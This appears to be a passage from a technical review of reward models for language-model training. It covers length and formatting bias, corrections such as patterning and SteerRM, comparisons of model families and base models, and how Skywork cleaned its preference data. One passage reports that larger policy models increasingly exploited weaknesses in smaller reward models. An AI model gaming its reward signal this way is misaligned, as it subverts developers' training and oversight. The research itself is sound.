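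The Bradley–Terry loss helps to explain why. Suppose the longer answer is chosen in 60% of pairs, and in some pairs a reward model has no other information about which answer is better. For those pairs, it minimises its loss by scoring the longer answer $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher. Even this small gap ranks the longer answer first in all of them, although it is chosen in only 60%. On a Hard comparison where the model has only length to go on, it therefore always picks the wrong answer.

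Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the bias toward longer answers by balancing the data so that the longer answer was preferred half the time at every difference in length.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation with length before | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
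| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing the data by length removed the reward model's preference for longer answers, but also most of its accuracy advantage over guessing. Balancing discards some pairs, which may account for part of the drop. On RLCD, the model still preferred longer answers even though the labels no longer favored them, probably because length was a proxy for some other quality of the preferred answers. A data-augmentation scheme, by contrast, lowered the three correlations between reward and length to between 0.35 and 0.43 without any loss of accuracy.

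The choice of training dataset makes a large difference. The RM-Bench results include four classifiers with the same 13-billion-parameter base model, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different source.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% |
| Nectar | 61.5% | 55.5% | 45.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 86.7% | 60.3% | 23.7% |
| Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% |

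The classifier trained on Arena users' votes is barely better than chance when the two answers match in style. It mostly learned to pick the more elaborate answer.

Newer base models and carefully collected human labels have not solved the problem. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained reward models on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. A standard classifier built on Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% on Easy and 34.8% on Hard. Their design, which adds layers that refine the model's internal states and combine them in several ways, raised the Hard score to 43.0%. With the smaller Phi-3.5 as the base, the same design raised the overall score from 58.0% to 59.8%, but the Hard score fell from 34.7% to 21.1%. An average over the three measures can therefore rise because a model has become more biased.

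### Correcting the bias, and what it costs

The obvious remedy is better training data, which is how Skywork-Reward-V2 reached its scores. Two methods from 2026 work with the data or reward model a developer already has. Patterning (Wang and colleagues) changes how much each training pair counts and retrains the reward model. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model's weights unchanged and edits its internal state while it reads an answer. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

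| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning with three targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Patterning with fifteen targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| SteerRM, average of six models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 | not measured |

Patterning starts from a trained reward model, in this case one based on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 public preference pairs. The researchers generate many slightly altered copies of it and record how well each copy fits every training pair and each part of RM-Bench. If the copies that fit a certain pair well also tend to do well on Hard, then giving that pair more weight should improve the Hard score. Formally, the effect of training pair $j$ on benchmark loss $\phi_i$ is

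$$\chi_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big]$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on that pair, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance runs over the altered copies. The researchers then choose a target $d\mu$ for the change in the benchmark losses and give each pair the weight

$$\rho_j = 1+\alpha\,(\chi^{+}d\mu)_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention and $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$, which finds the smallest reweighting that should produce the target. The main target was 2 for Easy, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard, which asks for a worse fit on Easy and a better one on the other two. Some weights come out negative. For these pairs, 5.3% of the total, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

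Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% over five training runs, with a standard error of 1.2 points on the gain. It rose from 29.9% to 65.9% in chat but stayed at 29% in code.

The worst side effect was on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points to 52.2%. Hard accuracy rose to 89.1%, so the retrained model now tended to score short answers higher. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop in Easy accuracy to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, apparently because the longer answer was preferred. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop to 13.3 points without reducing the overall gain on Hard.

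The version with fifteen targets treats each part of RM-Bench separately. It avoids the collapse on harmless requests but lowers the RewardBench 2 score more. A simpler scheme that weighted pairs by length alone overcorrected, leaving accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score more than patterning did.

Patterning also takes a lot of computation. Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors, although the resulting weights can be reused. The weights raised the Hard score by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the test, so the gains on new kinds of style bias could be smaller. RewardBench 2 is only a partial check because the researchers also consulted it when choosing their settings.

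SteerRM uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks a language model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Sun and colleagues generated 500 pairs of answers with identical wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version and set the ten strongest to zero. One of the features they found responds to the asterisks that mark bold text. Most such features are in the language model's first few layers, which detect surface patterns.

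On the 2024 Skywork model, this correction raised Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 56.5% and lowered Easy accuracy from 88.9% to 83.9%. The gains across the six models ranged from 3.4 to 10.3 points. The correction is incomplete because it was designed to target Markdown, not length. One of the three Hard comparisons compares a concise right answer with a detailed wrong one in plain text, so it contains no Markdown to correct for.

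A cruder edit, which subtracts the average internal difference between formatted and plain answers, reversed the Skywork model's bias and removed most of its ability to recognise a right answer. The model scored 20.8% on Easy, 54.0% on Normal and 81.5% on Hard. Features chosen for one reward model can also harm another. Using the features found in the Skywork model on the reward model from Tulu 3, an open training recipe, raised its Hard score from 33.9% to 62.3% but cut its Easy score from 91.9% to 54.2%.

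A biased model gets some Easy comparisons right only because the right answer also looks better. Removing the bias should remove those successes too, so a lower Easy score is not necessarily a loss. The small declines on Normal and RewardBench 2 are more clearly losses. When the Easy score ends up well below the Hard score, as it did for harmless requests after patterning, the correction has gone too far.

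### Is style part of what people prefer?

People like clear formatting, so a reward model has to reflect this to predict their choices. Li and colleagues write of Arena votes that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Singhal and colleagues allow that rewarding length may be legitimate, because longer answers can be more informative. RM-Bench's concise versions are summaries, so they contain less information. A person who asks a chat question may reasonably want more than 40 tokens in reply.

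On this view, the corrections could make reward models worse at predicting human preferences. Suppose the preferred answer is the more elaborate one in 60% of ordinary pairs, and these pairs behave like Easy comparisons while the rest behave like Hard ones. Patterning with three targets would then lower accuracy by 2.7 points (0.4 × 14.2 − 0.6 × 14.0), while SteerRM would make almost no difference. Patterning would leave accuracy unchanged only if about half of the pairs behaved like Hard ones.

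Results for older reward models are consistent with this. Among the eight in the 2025 comparison with scores on both tests, accuracy on Hard correlates at about −0.6 with accuracy on PPE's votes. InternLM2-20B-Reward has the highest Hard score, 62.8%, and matches 61.0% of votes, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 has the lowest, 42.1%, and matches 63.6%. With only eight models, some of them closely related, the correlation could be due to chance.

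The eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models are an exception to this pattern, since ranking them by Hard accuracy gives exactly the same order as ranking them by agreement with votes. Resistance to style and agreement with people can therefore improve together, provided the reward model gets better at judging content. The corrections mostly reduce the influence of style without improving that judgement, which may be why they improve one kind of accuracy but reduce the other.

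The objection is also weaker against RM-Bench than it first seems, because every comparison there is between a right answer and a wrong one. A reward model can favour formatting and still score 100% on Hard, as long as correctness raises the reward more than formatting does. In the imaginary model above, correctness would have to add more than 1.5. The Hard score penalises reward models for putting style ahead of correctness, and few people would knowingly choose a wrong answer because it was better formatted.

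Many do so unknowingly. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. LLM judges, which supply many of the labels in open preference data, have a related weakness. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that their preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of whether a language model behaves as intended. A reward model meant to predict votes should reproduce these habits, but a developer who wants to train a truthful assistant would rather have the label the voter would have given after checking the facts.

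RM-Bench never compares two correct answers, so it can't show how much credit good formatting deserves when the content is equally sound. Measuring that would require data on people's choices between versions of the same answer that differ only in style. Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials on the effects of length and Markdown, which could provide that data.

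## Which families of reward model do well, and which do badly?

Among open models, a classifier scores highest on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and a generative reward model scores highest on JudgeBench. Models that score several qualities separately, or that output a distribution of scores, have mostly been no better than plain classifiers. The base model matters a great deal whatever the design. When Malik and colleagues kept the training data fixed, changing the base model moved the RewardBench 2 average by up to 8 points among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Going up to 70 billion parameters added 3 or 4 points.

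Reward models from different teams usually differ in design, base model, training data and size at once, so a gap between two of them shows which to use but not why it is better. The few comparisons that isolate a single cause are a test of DPO models against classifiers, a test of a generative model against a classifier, and the training runs by Malik and colleagues.

The multi-objective models in the table give each answer a separate score for each of several qualities, and the distributional models give a range of plausible scores. The figures come from Liu and colleagues' paper on Skywork-Reward-V2, the *Skill-RM* paper, Wang and colleagues' paper on the diffusion reward model, and the developers' own reports. A dash means that none of these sources gives a score.

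| Family | Model | Parameters | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | InternLM2-20B-Reward | 20 billion | 56.3% | 72.1% | 64.3% |
| Classifier | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70 billion | 76.5% | 75.4% | 70.2% |
| Classifier | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Classifier | WildReward-8B (2026) | 8 billion | – | 77.2% | 66.0% |
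| Multi-objective | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 66.5% | 69.2% | 59.7% |
| Multi-objective | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340 billion | – | 69.5% | – |
| Implicit (DPO) | Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 13 billion | – | 63.8% | – |
| Generative | DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 27 billion | 64.4% | 72.4% | 63.0% |
| Generative | RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.1% |
| Generative | J1-Llama-70B | 70 billion | – | 82.7% | 60.0% |
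| Generative | RationaleRM-Qwen3-30B-A3B (2026) | 30 billion | – | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| Generative | Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM | 235 billion | – | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Distributional | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | 76.7% | 65.9% | 57.5% |
| Distributional | DRM-Multi-8B (2026) | 8 billion | 65.6% | 68.8% | 58.6% |

### Classifiers

Most of these classifiers compute their scores in the same way, so the differences between them come mainly from training data and base models. More data is not always better. InternLM2-20B-Reward was trained on 2.4 million preference pairs, about thirty times as many as Skywork's 2024 models, but it scores 56.3% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. On RM-Bench, however, InternLM2 scores higher, at 72.1% to Skywork's 64.7%.

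INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B was trained on Skywork's preference pairs with a modified loss. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), its developers had GPT-4o grade how much better each chosen answer was than the rejected one, and the loss gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap. The model beats the much smaller Skywork models of its generation on most tests, but it is unclear how much of that comes from the weighting and how much from its size.

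Changing the loss or the output layer did not improve accuracy in the one model series where Liu and colleagues could compare these changes. They tested several 27-billion-parameter reward models derived from Gemma 2, and the ordinary Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 had the highest average score. They caution that the result may not apply to other series.

WildReward, the February 2026 model trained on users' reactions, also returns a single score. Peng and colleagues trained it to predict a grade $y$ from 1, when the user rejected the answer, to 4, when the user was clearly satisfied. The model estimates the probability that the grade exceeds each of the three lower levels, and adds these up:

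$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

WildReward-8B scores lower than INF-ORM on the original RewardBench (86.0% against 95.1%) but much higher on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons (69.7% against 54.0%). Peng and colleagues think it does better on the Hard comparisons because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. The two models also differ in base model and size, so the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

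### Multi-objective models

ArmoRM-Llama3-8B rates each answer on 19 qualities, including helpfulness, coherence and instruction-following. A gating layer combines the ratings into one score, with weights that depend on the prompt. The model's training data contains 569,000 answers from several public sources, and each source has ratings for only some of the 19 qualities.

The design lets a developer see why an answer scored well, and a separate score for verbosity should, in principle, keep length from affecting the score for correctness. Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, tested this on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which outputs both scores. They plotted correctness against verbosity for concise and detailed versions of right and wrong answers. If the scores worked as intended, right answers would score higher on correctness at either length, and detailed answers would score higher on verbosity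 whether right or wrong.

Right and wrong answers separated only in the safety domain, where one answer refuses a request and the other complies. In maths and code, the two groups largely overlapped. The model's accuracy was also higher for safety, at 87.5%, than for maths and for code, at about 60% each.

Splitting a reward model's score into parts doesn't give the model any new ability to check an answer. An output named "correctness" is trained to match the correctness ratings that people gave. If the model can't find the faulty step in a proof, it can only learn what highly rated answers tend to look like.

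### Implicit rewards from DPO

RM-Bench includes a comparison of DPO models and classifiers, all with 13 billion parameters and from the Tulu 2.5 series. Each DPO model and its matching classifier were trained on the same 60,000 preference pairs. Liu and colleagues scored the DPO models both with and without the reference model, which is the language model before DPO training.

| Training data | Classifier | DPO with reference | DPO without reference |
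|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

DPO wins on all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points, when the reference model is used. Without the reference model, it loses on all four and scores below the 50% expected from guessing on two of them.

The way the score is calculated helps to explain the drop. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and every term is negative or zero, so long answers get very low totals. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 40-token answer totals −20 and a 350-token answer totals −175, so raw probability would favour the short answer almost regardless of content. Subtracting the reference model's total cancels most of this effect. If the reference model gives the two answers −20 and −175, and the trained model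 gives them −19 and −170, the differences are 1 and 5. The long answer now scores higher because training raised its log-probability more.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model is also the reason DPO beats classifiers, but the test doesn't establish this. DPO training fits the difference between the two models to the preference data, so the trained model was never meant to work as a score without the reference. Its failure alone shows that the reference is necessary, but doesn't explain why the complete score outperforms a classifier.

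The advantage may also depend on the test. Razin, Lin and colleagues compared the same two designs and present implicit reward models as the worse one. The 13-billion-parameter models here are weak by current standards, and the best scores 62.1% on a test where the leading classifier of the same year scored 70.1%. An implicit reward model also takes more compute to run than a classifier of the same size, because both the trained model and the reference model have to process every answer.

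### Generative reward models

Developers usually train the latest generative reward models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several judgements of the same pair of responses, and an optimiser makes those that reach the right verdict more likely. For the reward model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA sampled eight judgements per prompt.

Writing out reasoning before judging helps a reward model more when answers can be checked than when it must predict which of two acceptable answers a person would prefer. J1-Llama-70B, which reasons first, and INF-ORM, which does not, both have 70 billion parameters and Llama bases. J1 leads by 72.9% to 64.4% on PPE's verified answers, but only by 66.3% to 64.2% on PPE's human votes. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long answers, similarly reports that generative models do better than classifiers on reasoning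 questions.

Reward models also do better when their base model is already good at reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, RM-R1 scores 79.1% on RM-Bench when built from an ordinary Qwen chat model, and 83.9% when built from a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek's long reasoning.

Sampling more judgements and combining them brings smaller gains. A majority vote over 32 judgements raises J1-Llama-70B from 72.9% to 73.7% on PPE's verified answers. Combining judgements raises DeepSeek-GRM-27B from 60.4% to 63.2% on the same test, with a second model selecting which judgements to count.

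Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a classifier and a generative model on the same labelled pairs, both starting from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The generative model was clearly more accurate on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of the two designs, but only the generative model could learn from the dataset's written explanations of people's choices. Its lead largely disappeared when the researchers used the two models to provide rewards in training.

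Part of the difficulty is turning a comparison into a number. One common method uses the probability the model assigns to the word that names the first answer as the winner. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has settled the verdict. The probability then shows little about how much better the winner is. Another method compares every pair of answers and counts wins. For 16 answers to one prompt, that takes 120 written judgements, compared with 16 scores from a classifier. The judgements can also contradict one another, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

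The order of the answers can also affect a judge's verdict. J1-Llama-8B scores 42.0% on JudgeBench, worse than guessing. A judge can score that low without preferring wrong answers if its verdict changes when the answers are swapped and the test counts such reversals as failures. A classifier that scores each answer separately cannot make this error.

#### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Developers can also check a generative model's written assessment. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons 19 language models gave for their verdicts with those of human experts. One prompt asked for advertisements for a product called "Tips", with a limit of 100. The expert gave four reasons, including that one answer broke the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 chose the same answer as the expert and matched three of the reasons. The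 smaller o3-mini also chose that answer but matched none of them. It praised the emoji and accepted the answer's stated length of under 100 characters.

The researchers then trained RationaleRM to give the right verdict for the right reasons. Its reward in training is the product of two terms. One is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and the other measures how well the model's list of reasons matches the expert's:

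$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of reasons the expert gave, $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the expert gave four reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. The reward for a correct verdict is then (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the model's second and third reasons matched instead, the reward would be about 0.29, so the model learns to put the important reasons first.

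This raised accuracy by about 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench compared with training that rewarded only the verdict. The share of human reasons that the model recovered rose from 25% to 37%. The strongest language models in the comparison recovered only about 40%, though experts might disagree about some of the missing reasons.

#### NVIDIA's generative models

The largest open reward models of 2025 and 2026 are generative and come from NVIDIA. In September 2025, NVIDIA (2025) reported that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench. The model grades how well an answer follows a principle that the user supplies. In December, NVIDIA (2025) released Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM, which gives each of two answers a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 6 (the second is much better).

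NVIDIA's 235-billion-parameter model is the strongest in the table on JudgeBench. NVIDIA's figure of 87.4% counts every pair equally, while the 80.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gives the four subjects equal weight. With the subjects weighted equally, NVIDIA's model scores 90.2%, 10 points higher than Skywork's. On RM-Bench, the far smaller Skywork model leads by 92.8% to 87.3%. NVIDIA's model gets 96.9% of the maths comparisons right but only 76.5% of the chat comparisons, where the wrong answer contains a false statement.

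NVIDIA's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026) followed in March, with additional chat data. In June, NVIDIA (2026) released a version with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active per token. Users can give it their own principles, such as that an answer about today's weather must disclose the lack of live data. The model should then favour an answer that does so over one that lists typical temperatures. Neither model's card gives accuracy scores.

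NVIDIA built the largest version mainly to make the reward model harder to exploit, rather than to improve benchmark scores. In the technical report for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA reports that larger policy models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller. Written reasoning reduced the problem but left substantial failures. The largest version is expensive to run because it needs at least eight of NVIDIA's latest processors or sixteen H100s.

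Other teams are trying to make generative models use less compute. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes a model that writes out its reasoning only when its answer is uncertain. The 32-billion-parameter version scores 79.2% on RM-Bench, about the same as the version of RM-R1 trained from a chat model. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines a quick numerical score with written reasoning.

### Models that output a range of scores

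Developers built distributional models to reflect disagreement among people. URM, the family that scored the Schrödinger's cat answers, predicts an average and a spread for each quality. QRM predicts quantiles, the values that given shares of the scores should fall below. Both fix the form of the distribution in advance.

The diffusion reward model (DRM), released in September 2026, drops that restriction. A language model with fixed weights reads the prompt and answer and passes its internal state to a small second network, which turns random noise into a score in ten steps. The score varies with the noise, and by default the model averages 32 scores. If some people would love an answer and others would hate it, the scores can form two clusters. The scores formed separate clusters for 63.2% of HelpSteer2 answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, compared with 37.6% of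 answers whose ratings differed by at most one point.

The evidence that DRM improves accuracy is weak. Wang and colleagues report that it averages 66.2% over six columns of results, against 62.3% for ArmoRM and 64.1% for QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2. But QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 is based on Llama 3.1 and DRM uses a reward model based on Llama 3, although they present the comparison as one with the same data and base model.

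The RMB column also appears to mix two measures. DRM's RMB score is its accuracy on pairs, while ArmoRM's 64.6% matches its score in *Reason Only When Needed* for all of RMB, including the harder best-of-N part. Without the RMB column, DRM averages 63.9%, QRM 64.7% and ArmoRM 61.9%. Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 paper gives ArmoRM higher scores on JudgeBench and RM-Bench, and using those scores shrinks DRM's lead over ArmoRM to about half a point.

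Comparing DRM with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the classifier whose language model it reuses, is more informative. That classifier averages 63.1% on the same five columns, so replacing its output layer and training on new data raised the average by less than a point.

A range of scores may be more useful for deciding when to trust the model. When DRM skipped the 30% of RMB helpfulness pairs on which it was least certain, its accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. When it had to choose an answer every time, penalising uncertain candidates improved its choices by less than half a point. Single scores can also indicate when to trust a model. Peng and colleagues found that WildReward was more accurate when the gap between its scores for the two answers was wider. Without a test of both methods on the same pairs, it is unclear how much the full range adds.

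QRM-Gemma-2-27B, also in this family, was among the leaders on RewardBench 2 at release, but Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 52.3% on PPE's votes. That is so close to chance that they may well have run the model incorrectly.

### Base model, training stage and size

The best evidence on base models comes from the 120 classifiers that Malik and colleagues trained for RewardBench 2. All the classifiers used the Bradley–Terry loss, but they varied in base model, training data, learning rate and number of passes over the data. The training pairs came from Tulu 3 (about 270,000, labelled by GPT-4o) and Skywork (about 80,000, taken from existing datasets). The table shows the best classifier for each base model when trained on both datasets.

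| Base model | Average | Factuality | Maths | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9% | 72.0% | 61.2% | 82.7% | 54.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 68.2% | 73.3% | 57.9% | 89.8% | 60.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 68.7% | 75.2% | 62.8% | 86.0% | 64.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 68.7% | 76.4% | 61.7% | 86.4% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8% | 74.3% | 61.7% | 89.6% | 76.4% |
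| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2% | 69.9% | 68.3% | 83.1% | 71.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3% | 74.7% | 71.6% | 79.8% | 87.6% |
| Tulu 3 70B, after supervised fine-tuning | 72.2% | 80.8% | 67.8% | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1% | 81.3% | 69.9% | 88.4% | 88.3% |

Llama 3.1 Instruct is the most dependable base. Trained on the Tulu data alone, its 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.4%, while the other models of similar size scored 62.0% to 63.7%. Trained on the Skywork data alone, it scored 70.5%, against 64.5% to 66.7%. With both datasets, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct was half a point ahead of Llama, which is well within sampling error. Qwen's strengths are maths and questions with several right answers, and its main weakness is safety. It scored 1.7 points higher on maths than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but that lead means little with only 183 maths prompts.

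All five 8-billion-parameter models in the table descend from the same pretrained Llama model, but their averages range from 64.9% to 72.8%. Later training as a chat assistant therefore makes a large difference, and most of the gain comes from learning to follow instructions. Tulu's later stages, DPO and reinforcement learning, raised factuality scores and lowered safety scores, adding only half a point to the average. Malik and colleagues note that the Tulu chat models have similar strengths and weaknesses.

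Reward models trained on the Skywork and Tulu datasets have different strengths. When the base model was Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, training on the Skywork data gave 93.7% on Focus, which tests whether an answer addresses the question, and 62.9% on factuality. Training on the Tulu data gave 71.3% on Focus and 74.3% on factuality. Training on both gave 88.9% and 73.3%, close to the better result in each domain.

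Larger models did better overall. Increasing the size from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the average score by 4.0 points for Tulu and 3.3 for Llama Instruct. The gains were in factuality, maths and ties, while scores on precise instructions fell by about 2 points in both families. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu model still scored slightly below the 8-billion-parameter Llama Instruct model, so choosing a better chat model made up for a ninefold difference in size.

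A second pass over the training data can also help. Developers have usually trained reward models for only one pass, or epoch, to avoid overfitting. But for eight of the 18 combinations of base model and training data, the best reward model had trained for two. This shows that a second epoch isn't necessarily harmful, but it doesn't measure the average effect.

These runs may understate the advantages of Llama Instruct over Tulu, and of large models over small ones. Malik and colleagues picked the best run in each group by its score on the benchmark itself, which favours bases with more runs. They ran most of their early experiments on the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 and only a few on the 70-billion-parameter models.

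Size is a much poorer guide to accuracy when comparing models from different teams. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores 69.5% on RM-Bench and matches 59.3% of PPE's votes. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B, with less than a five-hundredth of the parameters, scores 74.4% and 65.3%. NVIDIA's successor to the 340-billion-parameter model is one-fifth its size and scores 72.2% and 64.2%. The comparison shows that better data and newer base models can more than make up for a smaller size. It doesn't show that size is useless, because these models differ in almost everything.

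Larger reward models sometimes score about the same as smaller ones trained on similar data. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that Wang and colleagues trained on Skywork's pairs for their patterning study scored 42.4% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons before any correction, and Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scores 42.1%. Generative models seem to benefit more from size. The 70-billion-parameter version of J1 scores 13.7 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version on PPE's verified answers, probably because a larger model makes fewer mistakes in its reasoning.

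### Shared lineage

Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench are related. If they count as variations on one recipe, the top 20 contains only about five independent successes.

Much of this common ancestry goes back to Skywork. Other developers fine-tuned its 2024 reward models or reused its 80,000 preference pairs. Skywork later found that 4,957 of the original pairs overlapped with RewardBench's test prompts, and removed them for version 0.2. INF-ORM's developers started from the cleaned version, but a model trained on the original pairs could owe part of its RewardBench score to the overlap.

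The base models also come from few sources. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard as of September 2025. Five developers made them, and all ten are built on Gemma 2 or a version of Llama 3.

Related models can share preferences as well as abilities. Malik and colleagues had their reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its close relatives slightly higher than other reward models did, even among reward models trained on the same data. Because related reward models may share a bias, their agreement on an answer is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated ones.

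Newer models tend to be built on base models other than Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but some of them are again closely related to each other. RationaleRM and NVIDIA's 235-billion-parameter model, which have the two highest JudgeBench scores in the table, both start from Qwen3 models and are trained on HelpSteer3.

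## What raised the accuracy of open reward models in 2025?

Most of the rise came from better training labels. The best open reward model of 2024, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averages 73.8% over seven benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, released in July 2025, averages 85.8% with about a ninth of the parameters and the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Its developers spent nine months cleaning public preference data. Adding more of this data without cleaning it made almost no difference.

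| Benchmark | First-generation Skywork model, 8B | INF-ORM, 70B | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1% | 95.1% | 96.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8% | 76.5% | 84.1% |
| PPE, human votes | 62.2% | 64.2% | 77.3% |
| PPE, verified answers | 62.5% | 64.4% | 83.4% |
| RMB | 66.6% | 70.5% | 86.4% |
| RM-Bench | 64.7% | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| JudgeBench | 62.9% | 70.2% | 80.0% |
| Average | 69.1% | 73.8% | 85.8% |

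The fairest comparison is with the model in the first column, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. It has the same base model and the same kind of output layer as its successor, but it learned from about 80,000 pairs instead of 26 million and scores 16.7 points lower. The training settings changed too, though Liu and colleagues report that their much larger batch size saved computing time without affecting the final scores. The older scores are a little uncertain. In the notes published with the models, Liu and colleagues give the first-generation model 72.1% on RM-Bench, which would cut the gap to 15.6 points.

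### How Skywork cleaned up the data

The SynPref-40M collection contains 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote at least some of the text in over 99% of the pairs. Coding tasks and requests for information make up more than 70% of them.

The first stage of the clean-up covered about a million pairs in eight rounds, starting from the 80,000 pairs used to train the first-generation models. Language models wrote notes on each pair, describing the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge it. People then labelled some of the pairs using these notes. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult other language models, but they made the final decision themselves and discarded pairs they could not decide on.

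Liu and colleagues call these verified labels "gold". Fewer than 20 people, including some of the paper's authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at $0.10 to $0.70 each. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels over nine months, less than half a percent of the final 26 million.

The gold labels served first to find the reward model's mistakes. In each round, the team trained a reward model, ran it on the gold pairs, and searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those it had got wrong or was unsure about. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice, the number of similar pairs to retrieve was

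$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the better answer leads by 1 point, so that $p$ is 0.73. Then 8 × 0.27 is 2.16, and the search returns three pairs. It returns eight if the better answer trails, and only one if it leads by 3.

Several language models then relabelled the retrieved pairs. Their prompts included up to eight similar gold pairs with human labels as examples. Each language model judged each pair several times, and the team combined the judgments, first within each model and then across models. The team then added the relabelled pairs to the training data for the next reward model.

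The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without new human labels. It used the best reward model from the first stage and a second one trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair kept its original label if the second model agreed with it and either the first model or the language models did too. The language models only judged pairs whose label the first model disagreed with.

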